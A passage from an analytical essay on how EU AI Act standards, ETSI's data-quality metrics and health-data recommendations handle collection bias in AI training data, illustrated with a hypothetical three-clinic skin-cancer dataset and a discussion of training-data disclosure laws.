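These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), a 2026 amendment delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the law lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the supporting standards were not ready.

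Those standards would turn phrases like "sufficiently representative" into technical instructions. A provider could still choose another method, but according to JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, a system built to it is legally presumed to comply. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then an extended one in August.

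In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026. They also agreed that a draft could skip the final vote if its public consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then wait for the next version. A year later, the European Parliament reported that only the standard on quality management had appeared. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, had listed both drafts on data and bias as under development.

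The dataset draft, prEN 18284, is the closest thing to an official collection guideline. Work on it began in September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. According to CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the standard will include requirements for design choices and collection, and metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. It would therefore go further than part 3 of the ISO/IEC series. An outline from June 2025 also had chapters on planning, raw data, labeling and the independence of test data.

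The companion draft, prEN 18283, covers bias from both the data and the design of the model. CEN/CENELEC's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* says this includes bias that is unwanted under the provider's and deployer's own specification of the system. So if a company never specifies that its skin cancer tool should work on dark skin, poor results on dark skin may be harder to classify as unwanted bias, although the law's rules on discrimination could still apply.

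A presentation by Davenport, who convenes the group responsible for these drafts, suggests that the experts lacked answers as well as time. Beside the section on measures of bias, the outline said "help welcomed". The group had also decided not to standardise the paragraph that allows providers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The paragraph gave a conditional permission rather than a requirement, there was little earlier work to draw on, and nobody knew how to turn "strictly necessary" into a technical rule. A team often can't tell whether it has left out an ethnic group unless it records ethnicity, so this is one of the areas where collectors most need guidance.

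A company that wants to sell a diagnostic system in August 2028 may have to collect its images in 2027 or earlier. If the delayed dataset standard appears after that, the company can use it to describe or test the images but not to plan how to collect them.

### ETSI's metrics on real data

A report from ETSI, a body best known for telecommunications standards, gives a definition, a formula and a worked example for each of 18 measures. Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that the developers also built an open-source tool that scores any dataset on these measures. ETSI tried the measures on two public datasets, and the results show that a score can fall far short of a check for collection bias.

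One dataset holds 32,561 records from the 1994 US census database, which researchers use to train models that predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. ETSI measured its coverage as

coverage = categories present / categories required

All five of the census's race categories occur in the data, so coverage was 100 per cent. A single Native American among the 32,561 people would have been enough to count that category as covered. Under ETSI's own definition of coverage, no significant group should be underrepresented, but this formula checks only whether each group appears at all.

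The measure called representation bias divides the rate of a favourable outcome in one group by the rate in another, so it does not count people either. ETSI notes that a result below 0.8 often counts as evidence of bias. In the census data, 10.9 per cent of the women and 30.6 per cent of the men were high earners, which gives a ratio of 0.36. The gap may accurately reflect unequal pay in 1994, in which case it is historical bias and not an error of collection.

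The dataset has 21,790 men but only 10,771 women, which the ratio can't show. Duplicating every woman's record would make the numbers almost equal but leave the ratio at 0.36. None of the eight measures that ETSI applied to this dataset detects the imbalance.

The second dataset scored almost perfectly on most measures, but its readings came from simulated aircraft engines, which makes the scores less impressive. To test accuracy, ETSI checked that the 192 readings from one temperature sensor on one engine stayed within three standard deviations of their own average. A sensor with a small constant error would have passed. To test for measurement bias, ETSI compared one engine's readings with the average for all 100 engines. This method can't detect an error common to the whole group, so it would have given a bias of zero for the three clinics whose blood pressure readings were all 3 too high.

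ETSI recognises much of this. It concludes that nobody can judge a dataset by its contents alone, and that checking the incomes in the census data, for example, would require an outside source such as tax records. It also recommends turning the definitions into a formal specification later. The measures are still useful for finding missing values, duplicates and inconsistent formats, but if a team publishes "100 per cent coverage", readers may wrongly take it to mean that the sample is representative.

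### Recommendations for health data

The STANDING Together recommendations address selection bias more directly. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the list of 29 items, some for those who make health datasets and some for those who use them. Makers should describe which groups of patients the data contains, which are missing and why, and how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity. Users should check how well a system works for the groups most at risk of harm.

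Answers to these items are more informative than a coverage score because they can give both a gap and its cause, as in "we have few patients over 80, since the clinic is up two flights of stairs." But the items mostly cover how to describe and use a dataset, not how to recruit patients.

### Skin photographs from three clinics

To see what such documents settle in practice, suppose a team wants to build a phone app to help family doctors spot skin cancer. The doctors will use a phone with a clip-on lens, but the team's photographs were all taken with professional dermatoscopes. Three clinics supplied 1,000 photographs each, one per patient. Clinic A specialises in cancer, and 600 of its photographs show malignant moles, compared with 100 at clinic B and 50 at clinic C. The team sorts the patients into six skin types, which have 1,500, 900, 400, 150, 40 and 10 photographs, from lightest to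 darkest.

The table applies the Dataset Definition Standard and ETSI's measures to this collection.

| Choice | Dataset Definition Standard | ETSI's measures | Left to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | cover the situations of use, and test in realistic proportions | all required skin types present | where doctors will use the app, and on whom |
| Camera | match the equipment used in practice, or estimate the effect of any difference | compare readings with a reference value | whether to buy lenses for the clinics |
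| Diagnosis | experts check a representative subset | agreement with a "gold standard" | whether that standard is a biopsy or a doctor's opinion |
| Diagnoses at each clinic | keep track of where each picture came from | no specific measure | how strongly clinic and diagnosis may be associated |
| Personal details | limit access according to each person's role | keep the risk of identification low | which details to record and publish |

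By ETSI's measure, the collection covers six out of six skin types, or 100 per cent. The 2020 guideline is more demanding because it requires test data to contain the different conditions in the proportions expected in use. Suppose that a tenth of the app's future patients have one of the two darkest skin types, and that the team sets aside 600 photographs for testing. The team then needs 60 of these patients for the test alone, but it has only 50 in the entire collection. It can find this shortage by applying the guideline, but only if it already knows the proportion of such patients, which neither document provides.

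The clinics' dermatoscopes differ from the lens that family doctors will use, so the guideline also requires the team to identify the difference and estimate its effect, for instance by photographing 100 moles with both. The team must carry out the final validation with the phone and lens, which avoids the mistake of testing a phone app on clinic photographs.

In this collection, 80 per cent of the malignant moles come from clinic A, so a model could learn to recognise that clinic's dermatoscope instead of the disease. This is the collection's most dangerous feature, and neither document gives a rule for it. ETSI's ratio would reveal the problem if the team treated the clinics as the groups. The malignant share is 5 per cent at clinic C and 60 per cent at clinic A, a ratio of about 0.08. But ETSI intends the ratio for groups of people, so most teams would probably apply it to skin type. That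 could mislead them, because melanoma is rarer in people with dark skin and a low ratio might be correct.

Both documents also leave the collector to choose which diagnosis to use as the label. Doctors usually take a biopsy only if a mole looks suspicious, so many harmless moles will have only a doctor's opinion as their label. Both documents call for a check on the labels, but neither gives guidance for when the best evidence, a biopsy, is available only for patients with suspicious-looking moles.

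The team needs more detailed records than it can publish without compromising patients' privacy. ETSI measures the risk of identification as 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the smallest group of people who share the same details. It gives 5 per cent as an example of an acceptable risk, which requires at least 20 people in every group. Only ten patients have the darkest skin type, so publishing skin type alone would put the risk at 10 per cent. Merging the two darkest types gives 50 patients, but dividing them by clinic and sex leaves six groups of about eight. The team therefore can't publish all three details and keep the risk to 5 per cent. It could keep the full records for its own checks and publish less, but outsiders couldn't then repeat those checks.

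### Laws that require a summary

For the largest datasets, lawmakers have mainly required disclosure. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data in twelve categories, including how they acquired and filtered it. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. These duties already apply and are separate from the Act's Article 10.

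Will Orr, who interviewed dataset creators with Kate Crawford, argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) that such summaries omit the most important information, namely why someone included the data and how anyone could object. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, mentions public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, but a reader can't tell from this which groups the data might serve badly. The leading companies also don't reveal how their crawlers prioritise pages, a choice that can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites.

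Orr doubts that more detail of the same kind would produce real accountability, but this seems too pessimistic for bias. Basu and colleagues found the countries missing from image datasets by analysing captions, without knowing why they were missing, and a law that required figures by language and country would make such gaps much easier to find. Outsiders do need the developer's reasons to decide how to respond to a gap. If a filter removed most of the text in some dialect, the right response depends on whether the developer intended this, overlooked it or accepted it in order to remove abuse.

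Asking developers to explain their decisions after collection may not work well because, as Orr warns, documentation tends to make improvised decisions look more orderly than they were. A dated plan written before collection, with a list of later departures from it, would show where the team improvised.

Companies will resist either kind of disclosure. xAI challenged the Californian law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and the company is appealing. Developers also have reason to fear that describing their sources in detail will help copyright holders sue them. A regulator could read the plans in confidence, which would protect trade secrets but leave the public dependent on the regulator's judgement.

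### Arguments over further rules

Supporters of common rules want datasets to be comparable. Diego Lopez, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for the 18 measures, told Markovic that the measures provide "a common language for assessing data quality". If two hospitals had to report the number of patients of each skin type at each clinic, a buyer could quickly compare their skin photographs. Rules also help establish responsibility. When a system fails on dark skin, an investigator who has the original plan can see whether the team never considered patients with dark skin or tried to recruit them and failed. Conference metadata rules provide some of this for published research, but they don't cover datasets that companies keep private.

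Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act makes excessive demands on high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment merely gave more time, with changes that were "more cosmetic than real". The workload is a serious objection for small teams. A hospital with two data scientists has to do much the same paperwork as a large manufacturer, which takes time away from finding patients. But the imaginary team above could have discovered its shortage of dark-skinned patients with an afternoon's arithmetic, whereas recruiting them after the app had failed would take months.

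Some of the cost comes from buying the standards. Part 3 of the ISO/IEC series costs 159 Swiss francs, and a team that also wants the measures and the process has to buy parts 2 and 4. The price is negligible for a company but not for a student or a volunteer project. Outsiders also have to buy the standard to check what a team's claim to follow it means. ETSI's report is free to download, so anyone can see that its coverage formula ignores the size of each group.

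Differences between fields are a better argument against detailed rules. ETSI suggests giving most weight to accuracy and reliability in industrial data, and to bias and anonymity in data about people. Even within a single field, Cappi and colleagues allow training data to contain far more examples of difficult situations, such as an aircraft's take-off and landing, than test data, so a single numerical threshold for representativeness would be wrong for either the training or the test data.

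This explains why the general documents mostly prescribe processes and records, and why they settle few of a particular team's choices. Smaller groups of specialists could set numbers for their own fields. Dermatologists could agree on the minimum number of patients of each skin type for testing a cancer detector, when a doctor's opinion can replace a biopsy, and how evenly diagnoses should be spread across clinics. They would need to revise the numbers as evidence accumulated, and an error in a shared rule would affect every dataset that followed it. But a freely available page of such rules would have settled more of the team's choices than either document in the table.
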